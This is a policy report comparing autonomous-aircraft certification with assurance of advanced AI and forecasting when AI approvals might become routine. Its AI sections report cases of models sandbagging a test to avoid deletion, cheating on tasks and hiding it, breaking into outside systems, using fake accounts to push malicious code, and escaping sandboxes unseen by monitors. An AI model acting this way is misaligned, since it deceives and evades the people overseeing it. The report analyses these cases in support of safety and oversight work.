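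Commercial drones in the United States relied on exemptions. The FAA granted the first in 2014, two years before Part 107, under a section of the 2012 Act that let the government exempt a drone from airworthiness certification. Officials had to consider the drone's size, weight and speed, and how close it would fly to airports and populated areas. In 2023 the agency began issuing exemptions for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Drone use grew faster in farming, where few people are underneath, than in delivery. By 2025 more than 2,000 operators were using drones in agriculture.

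Weight and location matter because they affect how many crashes hurt anybody. Imagine a delivery drone that falls out of the sky once in 10,000 flight hours, which would be scandalous for an airliner. It flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, one in ten of whom is outdoors. If the falling drone would strike anyone within an area of two square metres, the chance that it hits somebody is:

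100 people per km² × 0.000002 km² = 1 in 5,000

If one hit in ten is fatal, one crash in 50,000 kills someone. The drone then causes one death in 500 million flight hours.

These figures are all assumptions, and a heavier drone or a denser crowd would make the result much worse. Still, they show why the FAA could require less reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that this drone crashes less than once in 10,000 hours, its maker needs about 30,000 flight hours without a crash. Fifty drones could fly that in 600 hours each. The rest of the safety comes from where the drones fly and how little they weigh, which an inspector can check without examining the software.

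A drone can also handle an emergency more easily than an aircraft with people on board. It can open a parachute or land in a garden or an empty field, and the company loses only the drone and the food it was delivering.

Low weight helps much less if the drone hits a helicopter. A drone weighing a few kilograms can break a windscreen or damage a rotor, so operators still need a reliable way to avoid crewed aircraft. Of the pilot's functions, this has been the hardest to replace in delivery drones, and it became the main subject of dispute over Part 108.

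Delivery drones therefore only partly support the second and third explanations. The lack of a general rule probably kept the industry smaller but did not prevent flights. The absence of a pilot mattered mainly for avoiding other aircraft. The first explanation hardly applies, because nobody had to prove delivery drones safe to the standard required of an airliner.

### One pilot flying, one asleep

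Between 2019 and 2022, the European manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA to make extended minimum-crew operations possible, a much smaller change than a pilotless airliner. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could sleep during the cruise. Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights could begin as soon as 2027 or 2028. The idea was also a step towards airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight.

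EASA planned new rules and stated in *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* that flights under them must be at least as safe as today's flights with two pilots on duty. It also commissioned research, which started in late 2022. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed the industry and ran two sets of experiments in airliner simulators. One set covered normal flight and equipment failures, and the other covered fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking.

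Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes, including 15 minutes after waking when they were not supposed to take part in any decisions.

Most of the problems arose when something went wrong while one pilot was resting. Many pilots did not keep to the 15 minutes, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit quietly through an emergency. Research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In one scenario the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they discussed it. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking for all tasks.

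Detecting a sick pilot was also difficult. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average. The colleague can see sweating or a strange decision, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate, especially when the pilot was confused rather than unconscious. Software could look for illogical inputs, but in the cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. Toilet breaks were another problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average and the pilot at the controls could not leave.

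In June 2025 the researchers concluded that the flights could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal ones. The first explanation may partly explain this, because the evidence was limited. One of the experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned aids, so they could not estimate how well the aids would work. But there was also no good detector for a confused pilot, and a different standard of evidence would not supply that missing function.

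The final report affected the timetable less than some headlines suggested, because EASA had already postponed its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA may have seen the project's interim results by then. After the report, it stopped working towards separate rules for reduced crews and turned to a "smart cockpit" that would first help two pilots. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in place before it reconsiders, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's DragonFly automation project might stay at the research stage for years.

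The international pilots' federation goes further. In a paper to ICAO, it argued that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for the absence of one, and it doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks enough. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the EASA study's findings support their view of current technology. The findings do not support the doubt that the risks could ever be reduced enough, since better sensors and automatic cross-checks could change the result.

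One regulator lets Autoland land an aeroplane with no working pilot on board, but the European regulator will not let a healthy airline pilot sit alone with an autopilot for two and a half hours. They compare the machine with different people, so a system good enough for one regulator may fall far short for the other. Autoland has to do better than a passenger who cannot fly. The equipment in an Airbus would have to match an alert second pilot, who notices illness and wrong decisions and can take over at once.

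### Which explanation survives

| Case | Methods of proof did not fit | Nothing could replace the pilot | Rule-makers were slow | Forecasts were unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | Weakened; conventional methods were enough | Partly supported; it replaces only an emergency landing | Weakened | Not tested; no early public date |
| EHang EH216-S | Unclear; little evidence is public | Weakened for short, fixed routes | Supported after certification | Supported |
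| Delivery drones | Mostly irrelevant; low harm reduced the proof needed | Supported for avoiding crewed aircraft | Supported for growth, not for first flights | Supported by Amazon's date |
| Reduced-crew airliners | Partly supported | Strongly supported | Weakened; EASA had begun work on rules | Supported |

The fourth explanation survives wherever somebody named an early date. As with crewed aircraft, that does not identify what held up any particular approval.

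For airliners, the second explanation is the strongest. EASA was willing to consider flying with one pilot at the controls, since it had started a rulemaking task and paid for the research. It stopped because nobody could show it a substitute for some ordinary things a second pilot does. Removing both pilots would require all of those substitutes and many more.

The third explanation fits best when an aircraft can already do a limited job. EHang had a certified aircraft and licensed operators but no permission to sell seats, and delivery companies had working drones but no general rule to fly them under. Faster officials could have made a difference in both cases, but not where the technology itself was missing, such as a system to detect when a pilot is confused.

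None of the four cases depended mainly on whether a regulator would accept a trained network, so they are a poor test of the first explanation in its strict form. Daedalean's traffic detector is a better test. Its job is narrow and a pilot can check its warnings, so the lack of an announced approval suggests that learned software itself adds delay, although the company's small size and change of owner may have contributed.

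### What the faster approvals had in common

The aircraft and systems that got approval sooner had some combination of limited harm from failure, a safe fallback and a narrow task. Delivery drones had the first two and flew far enough to be useful. Autoland had a narrow task and acted only when the pilot, the normal fallback, could no longer fly the aircraft. A failure could still kill everyone on board, but they would probably have died without it. The EH216-S carries people over short, controlled routes, and its slower progress towards paid flights is consistent with the greater harm a failure could cause.

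Limiting automation to a narrow task was not enough to win approval. The European proposal covered only the cruise, the quietest part of a flight, and required a working autopilot, suitable weather and no serious faults before one pilot could leave the cockpit. It still failed, because an airliner may have hundreds of people on board and, if the remaining pilot fell ill, the only replacement might be half asleep. A developer who wants early approval should consider what happens after a failure before considering how to simplify the task.

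Four cases cannot prove this rule, particularly when their outcomes were known before anyone compared them. Several other differences could produce the same pattern.

Safety targets differ between countries, and no target has been published for the EH216-S, so its 33-month certification is hard to compare with European or American programmes. If the CAAC in effect accepted one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours while EASA demanded one in a billion, much of the Chinese speed would reflect an easier requirement. A European regulator could then have matched that speed by accepting more risk.

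Industrial policy also matters. The company that flies EHang's aircraft in Hefei is a joint venture with the city's state-assets commission, and the Guangzhou government announced plans for 100 take-off and landing stations by 2027. A government with money in an industry has reason to want quick approvals but also to fear a well-publicised crash. That fear may be why one accident slowed the whole sector.

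The benefits of approval also differed. Autoland can save the people on board, and Zipline carried blood to places with poor roads. Rutten and colleagues found that having pilots sleep in shifts would save airlines little money unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of such a change. A regulator has less reason to accept uncertainty for a small saving to airlines.

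The converted Caravans could help distinguish between some of these causes. They carry cargo, so a failure would endanger fewer people than an airliner's, but they are heavy enough to cause serious harm on the ground if they crash. If the FAA approves one to fly with nobody aboard well before any pilotless air taxi, under comparable safety targets and without a city government as part-owner, the case that aircraft are certified sooner when their failures would do less harm will be much stronger.

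## Whether aviation is a fair guide to advanced AI

The aircraft systems that regulators approved soonest had a narrow job, a safe fallback or little capacity to hurt anyone. Advanced AI often has none of these. The term here covers general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The same model may be used to write a shop's website and to search a power company's network for weaknesses.

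People disagree about what the record of autonomous aircraft implies for advanced AI. Some think aviation is the best available model for making AI safe. Others expect AI assurance to mature faster than aviation's, because software is cheap to test and AI can do much of the assurance work. A third group expects it to take longer, because nobody can define a general model's task in advance and models may behave differently during testing.

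### Aviation as the model to copy

Will Hunt argued for learning from aviation in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a white paper that the University of California, Berkeley published in August 2020. He found aviation companies moving cautiously, although many people feared that competition would push companies to cut corners on AI safety. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the aviation companies applied AI first to functions that safety did not depend on. Collins Aerospace later did the same with its altitude adviser, which a pilot can ignore.

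According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Hunt identified two differences between aviation and AI: developers revise AI models much faster than manufacturers revise aircraft, and the models are harder to understand than ordinary software. Only the first separates the two fields, since a neural network is just as hard to understand when it is used in an aircraft.

Later advocates have mostly admired how aviation learns from mistakes. An October 2025 article from the University of North Dakota, which trains airline pilots, puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard an American airliner at less than 1 in 98 million. It describes a system in which anyone in the industry can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists search the pooled reports for warning signs. Some AI organisations have already built incident databases modelled on aviation's. O'Connor, a former US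 Air Force flight test engineer, argued in an op-ed for Breaking Defense that they should also learn from flight testing, which has a long and often lethal history.

AI companies could use these lessons whether or not a model resembles an aircraft. But aviation's low death rate applies to airliners with two pilots, and the industry took about a century to achieve it. Autonomous aircraft are aviation's closest equivalent to advanced AI, and most of them are still uncertified.

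### Reasons to expect faster progress

An aircraft maker needs fuel, staff and an airframe for every hour of flight testing, whereas an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model overnight and pays only for the computing.

AI also accumulates service experience faster than any aircraft could. If 100 million people each used a model for half an hour a day, it would accumulate 50 million hours of use a day and reach three billion hours in 60 days. A fleet of 1,000 airliners would take about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

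The comparison with aviation makes AI look easier to assess than it is. An air crash is hard to miss, but a model may leave a flaw in a bank's software without anybody noticing. Most of a model's hours of use would also go on homework and emails, which reveal little about how it behaves when it controls a company's servers.

AI can also do some of the engineering. Anthropic's model, Claude, now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks, according to a critic's list discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business. If AI can do that much of the development, it can presumably do much of the checking.

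Anthropic has already used Claude to look for misconduct by other versions of Claude. After finding that Claude had broken into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. People could not have read that many in any useful time. But an aviation engineer would ask whether the reviewer shared the blind spots of the models it was checking. Closely related models may fail together, as two channels running the same program do.

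AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that a computer checks, but this helps less than one might expect, because a proof needs a precise rule to check against. Researchers had such rules for ACAS Xu, but nobody has a comparable formula for "do not mislead the user".

Outside review of AI companies has developed quickly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first trial assessment of this kind, came out in October 2025 with a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A year later, six METR staff had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). RTCA's first drone committee spent nine years without agreeing on minimum standards, but METR and Anthropic had an easier job because they only had to agree with each other.

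### Reasons to expect slower progress

AI models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a flight control program ordinarily cannot tell a certification flight from any other. *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so testers who read the model's output get less warning.

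Some models have also acted on such awareness. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The researchers had supplied the motive, so the experiment shows that a model can do this but not how often one would in ordinary testing.

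Evaluation awareness also undermines the statistics, which assume that test cases match real use. If a model can tell the two apart, running more tests does not solve the problem, because even 300,000 clean results might only show how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had realised they were being tested.

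The methods of checking may also get worse as models improve, which has no obvious parallel in aviation. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote there, which made the method look fairly dependable. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor this way as they became more intelligent. The paper's measures were imperfect, and the earlier finding may well have been right about the models available at the time. But a regulator who had based a rule on that finding in March would have had reason to revisit the rule eight months later.

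### Specifying the job and its limits

Engineers have never managed to write down everything a pilot does, and a pilot's job is narrow compared with a general-purpose model's. Aviation's usual answer is to restrict the aircraft to certain routes, weather or tasks. A company can similarly restrict a product built on a model, such as an assistant that only answers questions about tax, but the model's developer sells the model for almost any use.

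Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore argues for something more limited than models doing what people ask. In its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, it argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely and supports this with eight numbered claims. This resembles the rule that catastrophic aircraft failures must be extremely improbable. But aircraft engineers can derive a list of dangerous failures from the aircraft's functions, while Anthropic has to imagine how a model might cause a catastrophe, and one of its eight claims is that it has imagined enough of these possibilities.

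Even a short task can be hard to specify well enough. UK AISI tested whether models would cheat, meaning pursue a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested this way tried to. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. A high score may therefore show that a model found a loophole rather than that it has the ability being tested.

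The limits of a model's abilities are just as hard to establish. Test pilots measure how slowly an aircraft can fly before it stalls, and the manual gives the figure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

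Developers also cannot be sure where a model is operating. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Under EASA's learning assurance, this would count as leaving the operating domain, and a monitor would be expected to detect it, but no monitor stopped Claude.

### Who investigates an accident

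An agency independent of both the manufacturer and the certifying regulator usually investigates serious air accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Advanced AI has no independent investigator with comparable powers.

Anthropic investigated the break-ins itself. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access, including a fourth incident from January that nobody had noticed for about seven months. The company found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so the outside review was useful before it began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that review as one the company was planning with METR, whereas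 an airline cannot choose whether investigators examine its crash.

After Mythos 5's actions against real people, UK AISI had to examine an accident in its own laboratory and paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It could resume most of its work around the start of October, less than two months after reporting the incident. Aviation rarely corrects a problem that quickly. AISI also published its changes so that other testers could copy them.

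AI investigators also have better records than aviation investigators do. A flight recorder stores measurements and cockpit sound, whereas a transcript can preserve nearly every command an agent gave. The difficulty is knowing which transcripts to read. According to a blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a filter related to chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong if part of the monitoring was off.

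Assessors still rely on a lack of past incidents as evidence of safety. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a few weeks without a major incident give an even chance of only a few more weeks without one.

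### Stopping an agent that goes wrong

AI has a clear advantage over aircraft because a company can stop most software agents between two steps and hand the job to a person without causing a crash. The company can often undo any damage too. Anthropic's August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, because an agent cannot undo leaking a secret or attacking a hospital's network.

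UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that watch an agent and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when they detect a problem. This is close to runtime assurance in aviation, but aircraft engineers can make the monitor simple enough to develop by conventional methods. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual monitor for a frontier agent is another frontier agent, which is about as hard to assure as the agent it monitors.

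AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), measured how well such monitoring works. It found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working, which gives monitors something to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

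The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figure excludes refusals, which occurred in 64 per cent of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there.

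These tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so they do not show how often a model would escape in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

### Reviews of models that have been overtaken

An airliner's type certificate can be useful for decades because manufacturers keep building and flying much the same design. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, which leaves outside reviewers little time to assess each one.

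Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section on 20 October, 97 days later. A 97-day review would be fast in aviation, but this one did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the July cut-off.

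METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once the company trains a model without those limits.

The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from the risk report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

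In February, Anthropic called the risk from Claude automating research very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's argument did not adequately support this. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

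Closer access is shortening the delay in independent assessments of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, within weeks of the period it covered. But readers could not check much of it, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Aircraft makers also keep trade secrets from the public, but the regulator sees the evidence and has the power to act on it.

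### Release without permission

The most important difference is that an aircraft stays out of ordinary service until a regulator approves it, whereas companies release advanced AI models before anything comparable to a type certificate exists. Slow assurance in aviation costs the manufacturer money and delays the benefits to passengers. With advanced AI, people use the models without that assurance until someone develops it.

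Aviation has exceptions, including drone waivers and an American trial programme that lets uncertified aircraft fly real missions. But the FAA approved these flights in advance and could set limits on them.

AI developers sometimes hold models back themselves. Amodei counts delaying a Mythos model among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. But they can also change their own rules. Mowshowitz reports the complaint that, in the latest version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

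Outside evaluators cannot refuse approval either. Amodei compares METR's embedded staff to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. He also doubts METR's independence, since it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. His objection about authority is stronger, because better access can improve METR's findings but does not oblige Anthropic to act on them. UK AISI is a government body, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

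Legislators have so far focused more on disclosure than on approval. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It does not require them to hire an auditor or wait for an auditor's approval. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thinks this would set an enormously high bar. The draft would also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas in aviation the manufacturer has to show that its design is safe enough and the FAA can wait until it does.

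The European Union's AI Act comes closer to aviation's approach, but legislators have postponed the most relevant parts. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) describe how Regulation 2026/1744 changed the timetable.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
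| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so companies with high-risk uses will have had 40 months to prepare instead of 24. That is a slip ratio of 1.7, the same as for the FAA's small-drone rule.

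The high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards, which work much like an accepted means of compliance in aviation. A company that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards were running late when the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. A year later, on 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still addressed how the standards bodies were doing the work. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay does not change those requirements.

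Even when they apply, these duties will not amount to a type certificate. Most companies with high-risk uses will assess their own compliance. General-purpose models come under separate rules, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice also calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators, with exceptions. Developers do not need approval to release a model, though the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it afterwards.

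An air taxi can't carry paying passengers until the FAA certifies it, so if certification takes 16 months longer than planned, commercial flights start 16 months later. The EU's 16-month postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI systems didn't hold back sales in this way, because companies could go on selling the systems without meeting the requirements.

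## How long assurance for advanced AI may take

The records for aircraft, cars and medical devices give a rough idea of how long people may have to rely on advanced AI that nobody has assured. The estimate below is this report's own calculation from five examples. They are not a random sample and four are unfinished, so the estimated dates are lower bounds.

### Four milestones

Assurance counts as mature here once it has passed four milestones:

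- Usable guidance: a public or standards body publishes the evidence it expects, in enough detail for a developer to start collecting it.
- An agreed technical standard: a regulator or standards body publishes a final method that any developer can follow.
- A first approval: a regulator, or an assessor acting for it, accepts a product that used the method.
- Routine approvals: at least ten products from at least three companies have passed without each company negotiating a method of its own.

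Each count starts when an official body first assigned people to work on the problem. For small drones kept in sight, it starts when Congress ordered a rule. For drones and cars, a general rule counts in place of the standard. If an event was still pending on 1 December 2026, the time given is a lower bound.

| Technology | Work began | Years to guidance | Then to a standard | Then to a first approval | Then to routine approvals | Total |
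|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in aircraft | Oct 2018 | 3.2 | More than 4.9 | Not reached | Not reached | More than 8 |
| Detect and avoid | About 2004 | About 11 | About 2 | 1.1 | More than 8.4 | More than 22 |
| Small drones kept in sight | Feb 2012 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Small drones out of sight | June 2021 | 4.2 | More than 1.3 | Not reached | Not reached | More than 5.4 |
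| Cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic | June 2018 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | More than 3 | More than 6.5 |

Only one of the five, Part 107, has finished, and its task was the easiest. Operators could fly without individual approval as soon as the FAA issued the rule, so the last two steps took no time.

The effort to assure machine learning in aircraft dates from October 2018, when EASA set up a task force. The industry standard, ED-324, is still a draft more than 14 months after the end of the six-week consultation announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE lists its publication date as 31 December 2026, but this may only mean "this year", because EUROCAE also lists 31 December for two finished reports that SAE International and EUROCAE elsewhere date to 30 April 2021 and 12 December 2024.

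Even after the new standard is published, an applicant who follows it could still have to negotiate with the FAA over further evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model. The agency wants more attention to the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

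The first approval in the detect-and-avoid row is generous, since it was permission for a single NASA research flight in 2018.

### Cars and medical devices

The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules created a working party on automated driving in June 2018. The body agreed a framework a year later and adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020. The regulation covers cars that keep their lane and their distance in motorway traffic while the driver does something else. Germany approved the first car under it, a Mercedes, in December 2021. Japan had already approved a Honda under its own national rules in November 2020.

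The UN moved fast partly because it chose a narrow task. The first version of the rule limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and the driver had to take over when asked. But three years after the first German approval, only BMW had joined Mercedes, so approval was still far from routine. Meanwhile, driverless robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

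The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead authorised AI software before it published its first discussion paper on regulating AI that changes after approval. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. The discussion paper followed a year later. By January 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices.

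The FDA could approve IDx-DR first because it could measure the software's performance directly. In a study of 900 patients, the software was right for about 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it. A study of that size can measure an error rate of about one in ten, but testing cannot confirm that failures are as rare as the airliner rules require. Companies could get most later devices approved by showing that the devices were substantially equivalent to something already on the market.

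Experience with medical devices suggests that a narrow AI product with a measurable error rate may not need to wait for a standard. There is less reason for optimism about models that developers keep changing. In April 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies get planned changes approved in advance, and it finished its guidance on such plans in December 2024, 5.7 years later. Developers of advanced AI would need a similar process from the start.

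### When to start the clock for advanced AI

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It was the first government body with staff whose main job was to test the most capable models, which makes it the closest match to EASA's task force. Most of the dates below would be a year earlier if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and nine months later if counted from August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force.

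Advanced AI may already have passed the first milestone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out what developers should assess and document. It came 1.7 years after the start, about half the time EASA took. But the code leaves developers to set their own limits on acceptable risk, so a company can follow it without knowing how much evidence would be enough. Of the three cases below, only the fast one counts the code as usable guidance.

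### The sum

The fast case assumes that assurance for advanced AI moves at the pace it did for autonomous cars. At that pace, advanced AI would have had an agreed standard by November 2025. It still has none, so the fast case restarts that step today. It allows one year to agree a standard, another 1.5 years to reach a first approval and three more to reach routine approvals. That adds up to 5.5 years, or mid-2032.

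The middle case follows machine learning in aircraft, the closest match in subject, for as far as that record goes. It assumes that EUROCAE publishes ED-324 at the end of December, exactly five years after EASA's first guidance, and borrows the last two steps from cars:

3.2 + 5.0 + 1.5 + 3.0 = 12.7 years from November 2023, or mid-2036

The slow case repeats detect and avoid from beginning to end.

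| Case | Guidance | Standard | First approval | Routine approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | July 2025 | Dec 2027 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Middle | Jan 2027 | Jan 2032 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2036 |
| Slow | Late 2034 | Late 2036 | About 2038 | 2046 |

The last column is the least reliable, because neither cars nor detect and avoid had reached routine approvals. All three cases count the time elapsed so far as the full wait. The middle case is the best single guess, mainly because it concerns the same kind of technology, but with a spread of 14 years, five examples establish little.

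The calculation also assumes that an authority will have the power to approve a general-purpose model, which none in America or Europe has yet. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk uses are now due to apply in December 2027, 6.6 years later. If legislators proposed an approval law today and it took as long, it would apply from mid-2033, which is also the middle case's date for a first approval. The fast case would need a quicker law or developers who volunteer for approval.

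### If AI does the engineering

AI could shorten these waits by running tests, drafting documents and finding errors. It would do less to shorten the time people need to comment on a draft, pass a law or see how a product behaves in use. If E is the engineering time, F is everything else and AI makes engineering s times faster, the total is:

T = F + E / s

In the middle case, 9.5 years remain after January 2027. At least 20 of the 60 months that ED-324 will have taken were spent on ballots, comments and revisions, so engineering can account for at most two-thirds of the five years to a standard. If it takes that full two-thirds, half of the 1.5 years to a first approval, and none of the three years after that, engineering time (E) is about 4.1 years and the remaining time (F) is about 5.4.

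| Engineering speed | Years from January 2027 | Routine approvals |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 9.5 | Mid-2036 |
| Twice as fast | 7.5 | Mid-2034 |
| Ten times as fast | 5.8 | Late 2032 |
| Instant | 5.4 | Mid-2032 |

Doubling the speed of engineering saves two years, and making it instant saves only two more. Any further savings have to come from committees and legislatures.

AI could speed up some of the other work too. The FAA has begun using it to process drone waivers with less labour. Xcert AI, a finalist in EASA's September competition for AI systems, helps engineers with certification and compliance work, Ryan reports. But regulators will want to know whether they can trust such tools. EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output. A company that relies on the output without that check should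 have to qualify the tool first. AI therefore saves the most time on tasks where checking its output is much quicker than doing the work without it.

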